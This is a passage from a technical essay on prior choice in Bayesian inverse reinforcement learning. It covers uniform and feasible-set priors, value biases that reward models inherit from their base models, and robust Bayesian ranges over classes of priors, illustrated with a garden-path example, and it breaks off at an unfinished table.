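Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that limits two quantities derived from the rewards instead of the rewards themselves: the value of each state, and the advantage of each action, meaning how far it falls short of the best action in that state. The prior is uniform over all reward functions that respect both limits. The set of reward functions that explain a policy is then the same size for every policy. If the demonstrator never errs, they have to adjust the limit on values for each policy to achieve this. For the other two models, the result covers policies that give every action at least some minimum probability.

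The new prior also saves computation, because the average reward function over the feasible set has a simple formula and needs no sampling. Up to a positive scale and an added constant, it is:

| Behaviour model | Average reward of action a in a visited state s |
|---|---|
| Never errs | 1 if the demonstrator takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum-entropy | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann | log π(a given s) minus the log of the largest action probability in s |

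For someone who takes the path 73.1 per cent of the time, the Boltzmann formula gives 0 for the path and −1 for the grass. If the behaviour model is right, planning with these averages in the original environment produces a policy optimal for the true reward.

The results were less impressive in a new environment, a 10 × 10 grid where Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions so that "left" moved the agent right. Under the resulting policy, the agent mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same states. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered log π as a reward and found that it can lead to errors in new environments.

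At a fork where nobody has observed the person, the Boltzmann version of the algorithm assigns the same reward to every option. In the garden example, an assistant using it would have no preference between grass and gravel when the path is closed, whereas the posterior mean favoured gravel by 0.464. The method treats stepping on grass at one fork as unrelated to stepping on grass at another, so a dislike of grass at the first doesn't affect the rewards inferred at the second.

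Giving every policy equal weight settles only the part of the prior that demonstrations can revise. Lazzati and Metelli derive their averages for a known policy, so the recommendation for a new environment depends only on how the prior spreads its weight within the feasible set. They spread it evenly over values and advantages, which is convenient, but no demonstration in the original environment can support or refute that choice.

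The prior is also neutral only in the environment for which the analyst built it. Suppose that someone on the lawn can sit or stroll, that both keep them on the lawn, and that they can't reach the terrace. The new prior gives sitting and strolling equal chances of being best. Then someone builds steps, so that strolling leads to the terrace permanently. For a patient person, sitting is now best if it beats being on the terrace. With both of the prior's limits set by constants of 1, the probability of this is about 0.40 instead of one half. The analyst could construct a new prior for the changed garden, but it would be strange to change one's opinion of what a person values because someone built steps. Lazzati and Metelli avoid the problem by using the prior to pick a compromise between policies, rather than treating it as a belief. That is coherent, but the output no longer estimates what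 the person probably values.

### Flat on which scale?

There is an older objection to uniform priors, which statisticians have made since the nineteenth century. A distribution that is flat for one quantity is not flat for its square or its logarithm, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one scale to another. In the garden, the person took the path four times and the grass once. With β = 1, the probability that they value the path above the grass depends on what the analyst takes to be uniform:

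| Quantity with a uniform prior | Posterior probability that path beats grass |
|---|---|
| Each reward, between −1 and 1 | 0.83 |
| The probability of choosing the path, between 0 and 1 | 0.89 |
| The log-odds of choosing the path, without limits | 0.94 |

The original analysis, with three hypotheses of equal prior probability, gave 0.976. All four figures approach 1 if the choices continue in the same proportion, so more data can resolve this disagreement too.

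The objection also applies to Lazzati and Metelli's prior. For a single choice between two options, giving every policy equal weight means a uniform distribution over a bounded range of log-odds. In terms of the probability of choosing one option, the same prior has 2.8 times as much density at 0.9 as at 0.5, so it favours people who usually choose the same option.

In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whichever scale the parameters are expressed on. It sets the prior density according to how sharply the expected data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. In inverse reinforcement learning, some neighbouring reward functions predict the same data, so the rule returns a density of zero everywhere and gives no usable prior.

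### Experiments that changed the prior

Choi and Kim compared the posterior mean with the mode in a five-state chain. One action moves the demonstrator right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns them to the first state. Choi and Kim took the three middle rewards as known to be zero and inferred the first and last, whose true values are 0.1 and 1. They limited both to between 0 and 1 and used a record of the demonstrator choosing to head right, the best action, in every state.

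The mean gives the wrong action in the first state when the priors are Gaussian and centred on the true values. With a uniform prior, it gives the wrong action in the second state as well, while the mode still gives the right action in every state.

The Gaussian priors were only weakly informative because each had a variance of 1, which is very wide for a reward confined to a range of length 1. After truncation at 0 and 1, their means are about 0.47 for the first state and 0.54 for the last, compared with 0.5 for both under the uniform prior. The Gaussian and uniform priors are therefore nearly the same, yet the recommended policies differ.

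The difference arises because the best action depends on the ratio of the first state's reward to the last state's. If a demonstrator who tries to step off the end of the chain stays in place, heading right is best from the first state when this ratio is below 0.26, and from the second state when it is below 0.32. The ratio of the posterior means was between these thresholds under the Gaussian prior and above both under the uniform prior. If the two priors had instead given ratios of 0.05 and 0.2, the best actions would have been the same under both.

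More demonstrations would have helped. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so if nearly all the posterior weight lies well inside that set, the posterior mean does too. In the chain, a lot of the weight must still have been outside that set.

Choi and Kim also ran larger tests on square grids divided into regions, with one reward weight for each region. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 0.1 and recorded ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal demonstrator. They computed the posterior mean under a uniform prior and under the Gaussian that generated the weights. The figures are averages over ten sets of training data. Weight error is the distance between the true and inferred weights. Value lost is how far the policy that is optimal for the inferred weights falls short of the best policy, measured under the true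 weights.

| Grid | Weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, true Gaussian | Value lost, uniform | Value lost, true Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The true prior cut the weight error to roughly a quarter in all four cases, but it increased the value lost in two of them, including the grid with 36 weights.

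Part of the explanation is that weight error counts differences that have no effect on behaviour. A vector of 36 weights, each with a variance of 0.1, has a typical length of about 1.9, so guessing zero for every weight would give an error of about 1.9. The estimates under the uniform prior had larger errors than that. But multiplying all the true weights by 2.7 would give an error of about 3.2 without losing any value. Adding a constant to every weight would also lose no value here, because the regions cover the whole grid. The Gaussian prior specifies the likely size of the weights and centres them on zero, which greatly reduces the weight error but does little to improve the policy.

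This explains why the better prior might not help much, but not why it would hurt. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that it shouldn't hurt if the behaviour model is also correct. The behaviour model was wrong in these tests, because the likelihood assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator and the actual demonstrator was optimal. The tests also used only ten training sets, and the sampler may have stopped too early. The posterior mode led to far less loss under the same Gaussian prior, which suggests that the prior did not cause the poor result.

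The mode was not reliably better under the uniform prior, though. Its weight error was larger than the mean's in all four cases, and on the 32 × 32 grid with 64 weights its loss was 1.63, compared with 0.35 for the mean. The effect of changing the prior therefore depends on how the analyst summarises the posterior and whether they care about the rewards or the policy.

The Ising prior that Ramachandran and Amir used for adventure games has more structure. A state in these games is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, and neighbours often deserve similar rewards, since the lock no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The prior expresses this as

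P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s) R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. With J negative, similar rewards in neighbouring states are more probable, while H shifts all the rewards up or down. Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and compared this prior with a uniform and a Gaussian one on problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The smaller errors that they reported with the Ising prior are errors in the rewards. They did not publish the value lost, and the grid results show that one can fall while the other rises. They also designed the prior with these games in mind, so the comparison shows how much a suitable structure can help, and not how an analyst would recognise one.

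A newer comparison shows that a prior based on related tasks isn't necessarily a good one. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the approximate method AVRIL with its default prior and with a Gaussian prior whose mean and variance came from the known reward functions of several related tasks. On a 2 × 2 grid, the true reward was in one corner and the related tasks had rewarded two others. Neither prior produced a posterior that concentrated on the true reward in every square. In a simulation of treating patients with sepsis, the informative prior gave results that varied widely, which Mandyam and colleagues attribute to the prior's large variance. Averaging over tasks with different goals produces a broad distribution that is little help in predicting the next goal. AVRIL's approximation may also have contributed to the poor results, since it has produced badly calibrated intervals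 in other tests.

Mandyam and colleagues got better results by using the earlier tasks to estimate the likelihood instead, but their method changes the behaviour model as well as the prior's role, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The evidence from classical inverse reinforcement learning consists of a few early or small experiments, mostly in simulated worlds where the researchers knew the true reward.

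### Pretrained language models as priors

Much larger experiments exist for reward models, the neural networks that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people, or sometimes other models, have marked the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response y₁ to y₂ is

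exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so training a reward model amounts to inferring a reward function from choices.

Developers don't specify a prior for this inference, but they almost always start from a pretrained language model (the base model) and adjust it until its scores fit the preferences. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the scores of all the others depend on what the base model had already learned. The base model therefore acts like a prior, although it isn't a probability distribution over reward functions and training doesn't apply Bayes' theorem. The closest equivalent to changing the prior is to train a different base model on the same preference data.

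Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score a list of possible answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had previously classified the words as related to agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words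 and 2.33 agency words.

These ten models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference data and training settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stabilised without closing. With subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

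That looks like a prior giving way to evidence, but there were exceptions. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. The controlled runs used small models and tested one-word answers on two dimensions of value, so 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Even a large dataset, if it consists mostly of requests for help and information, may provide very little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom.

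Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models, which already gave agency and communion words different probabilities before any reward training. To compare two language models directly, they used a formula from the theory of chatbot training. When a developer tunes a base model to earn reward r while staying close to its original behaviour, the ideal result is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z,

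where x is the prompt, y the response, τ a constant that controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the base model in the place of the prior. Turning it round gives the reward that would transform any model π₁ into another model π₂:

r(x, y) = τ log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x).

The term c(x) can be any number for each prompt, since the same constant can always be added to every option in a state. After down-weighting words that neither model would use, Christian and colleagues found that the reward that would turn the small Gemma model into the small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

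A chatbot can therefore inherit leanings from both its own base model and the base model of the reward model used to train it, and keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour addresses neither source.

Other studies find that the base model affects other measures. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests whether they favour text from their own base model. It reports a slight but statistically significant preference of this kind for the Llama, Qwen and Tulu families, which remains when models are compared within the same source of preference data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved accuracy on the original RewardBench by between 3 and 14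 per cent. The base model's stage of training also mattered. A reward model built on the raw version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 72.9, while one built on a version already fine-tuned on example conversations scored 84.2. A difference in accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in values, since a better base model may simply understand the responses better. But these results confirm that the same comparisons can lead to quite different reward functions.

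Some odd preferences in a reward model come from sources other than its base model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines preference data as a possible source of several biases, including choosing the more structured of two responses 89.5 per cent of the time. If the people or models that labelled the data favoured structured responses, more data from the same source would strengthen the reward model's bias, and a different base model would learn it too.

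## Ranges of posterior quantities over a class of priors

The experiments described so far compared two or three priors at a time. Even when the results agree, an untested prior might give a different answer. Robust Bayesian analysis can cover many priors at once. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst specifies a class containing every prior they regard as acceptable, applies Bayes' theorem to each, and reports the range of the posterior quantity they care about, from the lowest value to the highest.

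Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, call computing these ranges the global approach. The local approach uses a derivative to measure the effect of a very small change in the prior. They favour ranges partly because a range is easier to interpret than a derivative. If the lowest posterior probability of a hypothesis over the class is 0.95, anyone whose prior is in the class should give it a posterior probability of at least 0.95.

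An analyst can use this method without doubting Bayesian reasoning. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) quotes Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesian statistics, who wrote that any opinion, especially the initial one, is "only vaguely acceptable". He concluded that we should also find out what happens when the initial opinion changes within a reasonable neighbourhood.

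### Classes of priors and the beliefs they express

The ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form

P(R) = (1 − ε) P₀(R) + ε Q(R),

where P₀ is the base prior and Q, the contamination, can be any distribution over reward functions. This class suits an analyst who trusts their prior but accepts that, with probability ε, they have misjudged what this person might want. With ε = 0.1 in the garden example, the prior probability of each hypothesis lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

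If Q can be anything, the class includes priors that nobody holds, such as one that puts a tenth of its weight on grass being worth exactly −0.37. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) therefore also covers smaller classes, including one where Q must be symmetric with a single peak and another where the whole prior must have a single peak. These unimodal classes suit an analyst who thinks moderate rewards are more plausible than extreme ones but isn't sure how quickly plausibility falls off.

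The density-ratio class contains every prior obtained by multiplying the base density by factors between 1 and k and then renormalising. It is a special case of the intervals of measures that DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981) introduced in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*. The class suits an analyst who believes their prior odds between any two reward functions are right to within a factor of k. With k = 2 in the garden, the prior odds of A against B can range from 1:2 to 2:1. Unlike in an unrestricted contamination class, no prior in this class gives weight to a reward function that the base prior excluded.

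Quantile classes put limits on the probabilities of a few statements. An analyst might put the chance that this person prefers path to grass at 50 to 80 per cent and leave the rest of the prior unspecified. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, considers this a natural way to ask people for their opinions, but warns that it admits "very wild priors". Moment classes fix averages instead, for example by requiring the expected reward of grass to be zero.

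Pericchi lists four requirements, taken from Berger, for a class of priors. It should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the analyst's uncertainty, and usable in many dimensions. The last requirement matters a great deal when each state has its own reward, because a problem with a hundred states then needs a prior over a hundred dimensions.

### Why a single reward function attains each bound

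For the ε-contamination class, we can find the range of a hypothesis H exactly. Write L(R) for the likelihood P(D | R), p₀ for the posterior probability of H under the base prior, and m₀ for the marginal likelihood, which is the average of L(R) over the base prior. Applying Bayes' theorem to the contaminated prior gives

P(H | D) = [(1 − ε) m₀ p₀ + ε Σ Q(R) L(R)] / [(1 − ε) m₀ + ε Σ Q(R) L(R)],

where the sum in the numerator covers only the reward functions in H and the sum in the denominator covers all of them. As Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019) show in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, the result is a mixture of two posteriors, one from P₀ and one from Q. Each counts in proportion to its share of the prior multiplied by its marginal likelihood.

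P(H | D) is largest when Q puts all its weight on the reward function in H that fits the data best. Weight outside H increases only the denominator. Weight inside H adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which raises a fraction below 1, and this amount is larger when the reward function fits the data better. P(H | D) is smallest when Q puts all its weight on the best-fitting reward function outside H.

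Let r(H) be the largest likelihood in H divided by m₀, let r(not H) be the same for the reward functions outside H, and let t = ε/(1 − ε). Then

highest P(H | D) = [p₀ + t r(H)] / [1 + t r(H)],

lowest P(H | D) = p₀ / [1 + t r(not H)].

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, credit these formulas to Peter Huber, who published them in 1973. The argument extends to posterior means because a posterior mean is a ratio of two expressions that are linear in Q, and such a ratio takes its extreme values at the corners of the set of allowed distributions. When Q can be any distribution, the corners are the point masses, which put all their weight on one reward function. Cozman (1997), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, uses the same property to reduce an infinite set of priors to a finite list.

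In the garden example, likelihoods relative to C are 20.09 for A and B and 1 for C, so m₀ is 41.17/3, or 13.72. With ε = 0.1, t is 1/9. Suppose Q is confined to the three hypotheses. For "prefers path to grass", which is true under A and B, r(H) is 1.464 and r(not H) is 0.073. Its posterior probability is 0.976 under the base prior and ranges from 0.968 to 0.979 over the class. For "values the path itself", which is true only under A, both ratios are 1.464 because B fits as well as A, and the posterior probability ranges from 0.420 to 0.559.

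If the person continues to favour the path, C's weight falls towards zero and the range for "prefers path to grass" narrows towards 1. The range for A approaches 0.429 to 0.571, slightly wider than after five choices. The upper limit comes from a prior that puts 0.4 on A and 0.3 on B, and the lower limit comes from swapping those two values.

The same ε can produce a much wider range when the data conflict with the base prior. The analyst who began with 90 per cent on C and 5 per cent each on A and B has a posterior probability of 0.691 for "prefers path to grass", with a range of 0.665 to 0.825. Because this prior gave little weight to the hypotheses that fit best, m₀ is only 2.91 and a small contamination in their favour has a large effect. Al-Labadi and Evans find more generally that the inferences they study are robust when the prior and data agree, but may not be when they conflict.

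Restricting contaminations to densities with a single peak narrows the range. When each reward has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the posterior probability that path has a higher reward than grass is 0.83. With ε = 0.1 and any contamination allowed in the prior on the difference between the two rewards, this probability ranges from 0.757 to 0.864. If the contamination must have a density that is symmetric around zero and peaks there, the range shrinks to 0.800 to 0.836. Any such density is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals centred on zero, so the analyst can find the range by searching only over the width of the interval.

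### Computing ranges from posterior samples

For density-ratio classes, analysts can calculate the range from existing posterior samples. Bayes' theorem multiplies every prior in the class by the same likelihood, so the factors between 1 and k carry over unchanged to the posterior. The odds of a single hypothesis therefore range from its posterior odds divided by k to its posterior odds multiplied by k. The odds that the garden walker prefers path to grass are 40.2 to one. With k = 2, they range from 20.1 to 80.3, or probabilities of 0.953 to 0.988. The probability of A ranges from 0.323 to 0.656.

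For the posterior mean of some other quantity f(R), such as the difference in return between two policies, the analyst needs the best set of factors. To test whether the mean can reach some value u, they need to know whether the sum of wᵢ (f(Rᵢ) − u) over the samples can reach zero, where wᵢ is the factor for sample i. This sum is largest when wᵢ is k for samples with f above u and 1 for the rest. The best factors therefore take only two values, and the analyst only has to find where to switch:

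1. Draw samples from the base posterior, compute f for each, and sort the samples by f.
2. For every possible threshold, give weight k to the samples above it and weight 1 to those below, and compute the weighted average. The largest average is the upper bound.
3. Swap the weights and repeat. The smallest average is the lower bound.

*Prior Density-Ratio Class Robustness in Econometrics* (Geweke and Petrella, 1998) describes a very fast method for getting exact bounds of this kind from the output of a posterior simulator. The extra computation is small in inverse reinforcement learning too. For a fixed policy, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so computing f for a difference in return takes one multiplication per state and no further planning. For the probability that an action is best, f is 1 or 0 for each sample, and PolicyWalk has already computed the necessary Q-values.

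How much more the garden walker values gravel than grass is 0 under A, 1 under B and −1 under C, with a posterior mean of 0.464. Over this class, the mean ranges from 0.290, when the weights of A and C are doubled, to 0.639, when only the weight of B is doubled. Doubling both A and B gives 0.482. In the earlier case where the path was closed and a detour to the gravel carried a penalty of 0.3, the detour was the better choice under the original prior, but crossing the grass is better under some priors in this class because the lower bound is below 0.3. Under the ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1, the range is 0.399 to 0.539, so the detour is better under every prior.

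For an identified quantity, the range narrows as data accumulate. DeRobertis and Hartigan show that in large samples it extends a fixed number of posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the posterior is bell-shaped, this number is about 0.28 for k = 2 and 0.90 for k = 10, so even with considerable doubt about the prior, the range extends less than one standard deviation each way. Geweke and Petrella found this approximation accurate for only some quantities in their econometric model, so the exact bounds are worth computing. The samples must also cover the whole posterior, because reweighting cannot recover a peak that the sampler missed.

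The ε-contamination class is harder to use because its formulas contain m₀, which samplers such as PolicyWalk never compute. The analyst must also find the best-fitting reward function inside H and the best-fitting one outside it. Each search is an optimisation over all the rewards, and usually requires planning again for each new reward function.

Ho (2018), in *Global Robust Bayesian Analysis in Large Models*, offers another method for large problems. He considers all priors within a given relative entropy (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of the original prior. He computes bounds on posterior quantities using sequential Monte Carlo and approximations to the likelihood. His method also identifies which parts of the prior most affect the result.

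### Freeing only what the data cannot revise

The class that Giacomini and Kitagawa propose varies only the part of the prior that the data cannot revise, which is how weight is divided within each feasible set. The lowest posterior probability of a hypothesis is then the total probability of the policies for which every feasible reward function satisfies it, and the highest is the total for which at least one does. In the garden, the policy that favours the path has a posterior probability of 0.976 and can result from A or B. Priors in the class can assign all of this to B or all to A, so the range for A is 0 to 0.976. "Prefers path to grass" is true under both, so its probability is exactly 0.976 for every prior in the class.

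The table compares these ranges with those from the other classes. The quantile class allows any prior probability of C between 0.2 and 0.5. The moment class requires the expected reward of grass to be zero, which here means only that B and C have equal prior probabilities.

| Class of priors | Prefers path to grass (A or B) | Values the path itself (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prior only | 0.976 | 0.488 |
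| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.968 to 0.979 | 0.420 to 0.559 |
| Density-ratio, k = 2 | 0.953 to 0.988 | 0.323 to 0.656 |
| Quantile | 0.953 to 0.988 | 0 to 0.988 |
| Moment | 0.953 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Only the split between A and B is free | 0.976 | 0 to 0.976 |

The ranges in all six rows are similar for path and grass but differ greatly for A, because the classes place very different limits on the split between A and B. The density-ratio and quantile classes have identical ranges in the first column, but only the density-ratio class limits the odds between A and B.

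Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, with enough data, the range of posterior means converges to the convex hull of the identified set, which is the shortest interval containing every value consistent with the true policy. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that no single policy has positive prior probability. The garden violates this condition because it has only two policies, but we can check the convergence directly. After five choices, the range for the difference between gravel and grass is −0.024 to 0.951. As C's weight disappears, the range approaches 0 to 1, whose ends are the values under A and B. More choices between path and grass would make the analyst surer of these limits but would not bring them closer together.

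This method works on larger problems when the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. The analyst draws a policy from the posterior over policies and finds the lowest and highest values of the quantity over the rewards in that policy's feasible set. After repeating this for many policies, the analyst averages the lowest values and the highest values separately. In Cao and colleagues' formula for the feasible set, the rewards are linear in the free numbers v(s), and so is the difference in return between two fixed policies, even in a new environment. If the size of each reward is limited, finding the lowest or highest difference is therefore a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve. Without such limits, the range can be infinite, as in the example of the slippery steps to the terrace.

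Economists have worked on a closely related problem. Norets and Tang (2014), cited by Giacomini and Kitagawa, developed Bayesian inference about the identified set for dynamic discrete choice models, which are largely the same as the maximum-entropy model. Their credible regions for preferences have at least the stated posterior probability, whatever the analyst chooses for the part of the prior that data cannot revise.

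### Which quantities deserve a range

The range for a raw reward depends mostly on the conventions used to write the rewards. Suppose the analyst adds 10 to the reward of every surface under hypothesis B. This changes none of the person's preferences, because they always walk on one of the three surfaces. But under the ε-contamination class, the range for the mean reward of grass shifts from [−0.539, −0.399] to [3.80, 5.06] and becomes nine times as wide. The range for the difference between gravel and grass does not change.

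Differences between one-step rewards can also mislead, because potential shaping changes them, as it did in the terrace example. Potential shaping doesn't change the difference in return between two plans that begin in the same place. It is therefore worth reporting a range for the difference in return between two policies, and for the probability that an action is best. Both quantities correspond to decisions someone might have to make, and moving the zero of the reward scale doesn't change them.

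These ranges are also more useful because they separate identified from unidentified preferences. The range for a difference in return shrinks as demonstrations accumulate in the original environment, but it may stay wide in a new one. A wide range shows the analyst that the demonstrations have not identified the preference there.

Even a psychologist who wants to know what a person values, rather than which plan to recommend, can nearly always put the question as a comparison. For example, "Does she dislike grass?" has no answer until someone says what grass is being compared with. If the alternative is gravel, the question becomes whether she would rather walk on gravel than on grass, which is about the difference between the two.

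The analyst should compute the range of a difference directly instead of subtracting one range from another. In the ε-contamination class, the mean reward of the path is between 0.420 and 0.559, and that of grass is between −0.539 and −0.399. Subtracting opposite ends gives a range of 0.819 to 1.098 for the difference, although the difference cannot exceed 1 under any of the three hypotheses. The correct range is 0.936 to 0.958, because the priors that produce one extreme for the path don't produce the opposite extreme for grass.

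### Classes that are too wide, too narrow or arbitrary

The most common complaint about this method is that a class wide enough to reflect real uncertainty about the prior gives ranges too wide to be useful. Pericchi reports that the class of all priors usually gives posterior probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. Classes that look much more restrictive can fail in the same way, as happened for A with the moment class. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) describes research on "Bayesian brittleness", which considers classes that fix only finitely many facts about the prior and also allow small changes to the likelihood. The posterior range can then be as wide as the range before any data, however much data there is. Sprungk adds that these results depend heavily on how one measures the size of a change.

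A wide range is sometimes the right answer. The range of 0 to 0.976 for A correctly shows that choices between path and grass can count against A but can never establish it. If the extremes of a range come from priors that no one would defend, the range is unhelpful and the analyst should exclude those priors, for example by requiring each prior to have a single peak. Pericchi distinguishes sensitivity analysis, where every prior in the class should be reasonable on its own, from the theory of upper and lower probabilities, where only the class as a whole has to be reasonable. A prior with a spike at one reward function is hard to defend in sensitivity analysis but may be acceptable as part of a class meant to represent ignorance.

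A class of priors can also be too narrow. Gaussian priors with slightly different variances will produce a short range, which readers may take as evidence that the prior hardly matters. The density-ratio class around the garden's original prior also leaves out some uncertainty, because it gives zero probability to everyone who likes gravel. An ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1 that included such people would allow a posterior probability of up to 0.14 for someone who values the path at 1, grass at 0 and gravel at 2.

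Giacomini and Kitagawa propose a measure of how much certainty comes from the choice of unrevisable prior. It is 1 minus the ratio of the ordinary credible interval's width to the width of a robust region, which has at least the same posterior probability under every prior in the class. In the earlier case where grass could be worth anything from −1 to 0, the 90 per cent interval eventually has a width of 0.9 under the uniform prior. The robust region has to cover the whole interval from −1 to 0, so the measure is 0.10. With the same data but a prior density that rises linearly to a peak at −0.5 and then falls linearly, the measure is 0.32.

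Choosing ε or k is also a judgement, so the method partly replaces one arbitrary choice with another. But the analyst doesn't have to settle on one value and can instead find the smallest k that would change the conclusion. The probability that the garden walker prefers path to grass can fall below one half only if k exceeds 40. The recommendation to take the detour to the gravel fails for some priors in the class once k exceeds 1.92. A reader who thinks the odds between A and B could reasonably be off by a factor of two therefore has reason to distrust the recommendation, but even a very sceptical reader can accept the conclusion about path and grass.

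The garden ranges above also assume the Boltzmann model and β = 1. Pericchi thinks imprecision in the assumed model of the data typically matters more than imprecision in the prior, so a narrow range over priors doesn't show that the inference as a whole is reliable.

### When learning widens the range

In 1993, Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied what they called dilation, where the range of a probability becomes wider whatever the data turn out to be. This is surprising because we would expect data to narrow the range, or at worst leave it unchanged.

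Suppose the garden also has a sand surface, and nobody has seen the person choose between sand and gravel. Under the base prior, the rewards of all four surfaces are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so the probability that the person prefers gravel to sand is one half. With ε = 0.1 and any contaminating prior allowed, this probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. The five choices between path and grass don't involve gravel or sand, but conditioning on them widens the range to 0.40 to 0.60. If the garden has ten separate forks, each with its own two surfaces and the same record of four choices to one, the range widens to 0.001 to 0.999.

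This happens because Q can specify both a preference about gravel and the rewards for everything else. One contamination assigns probability 1 to the person preferring gravel to sand and having exactly the rewards that best explain their choices at the ten forks. Because those rewards fit the data so well, this contamination gets far more weight in the posterior than in the prior, which raises the probability that the person prefers gravel. Another contamination uses the same rewards to explain the forks but has the person preferring sand. The effect doesn't depend on which choices the person makes, since some reward function always fits better than average.

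Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. An analyst who acts on the preference for gravel only if its lowest probability is at least 0.45 would act before watching the person at the forks but refuse afterwards, whatever they saw, so they might prefer not to look. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that collecting more data doesn't always prevent dilation, which also occurs in large samples in certain robust Bayesian models.

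For any single prior in the class, free information still has value. The difficulty comes from having one cautious decision-maker use all the priors at once, and from allowing connections between preferences that the analyst has no reason to suspect. Al-Labadi and Evans contaminate only the prior for the quantity of interest and keep the base prior for everything else given that quantity. In this example, their class removes the connections, so the range for gravel against sand stays at 0.45 to 0.55 however many choices the analyst records at the other forks.

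Density-ratio classes avoid dilation for the probability of any hypothesis. Both ends of the range depend only on k and the base probability, and they rise or fall together, so the new range can never extend beyond the old one at both ends. With k = 2, the range for gravel against sand is 0.333 to 0.667 both before and after the data. It starts wider than the ε-contamination range, but unrelated observations cannot widen it.

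## Local sensitivity: the effect of a small change in the prior

Local sensitivity is the rate at which a posterior quantity changes as one prior changes slightly. Calculating this rate takes less computation than finding the quantity's range over a class of priors, which in a large problem can require a long search through possible reward functions. Sprungk traces the idea to a 1986 paper by Diaconis and Freedman, who differentiated the whole posterior with respect to the prior. Watson and Holmes cite work by Ruggeri and Wasserman (1993) as an example of the local approach.

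### Mixing in a little of another prior

The posterior from an ε-contaminated prior, (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, is a mixture of the posteriors from P₀ and Q. Q's share of it is

w(ε) = ε m_Q / [(1 − ε) m₀ + ε m_Q],

where m₀ and m_Q are the marginal likelihoods of the data under the two priors. Write E₀ and E_Q for the expectations of some quantity f in the two posteriors. The expectation in the mixture is then E₀ + w(ε)(E_Q − E₀). At ε = 0, the share w grows at the rate m_Q/m₀, so the derivative of the expectation with respect to ε is

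(m_Q / m₀) × (E_Q − E₀).

This is large only if Q explains the data well compared with P₀ and also leads to a different answer.

In the garden example, Q can put all its weight on A, B or C. The table shows the derivatives for three quantities.

| Q puts all its weight on | m_Q / m₀ | Probability of A | Probability of A or B | Mean reward of gravel minus grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
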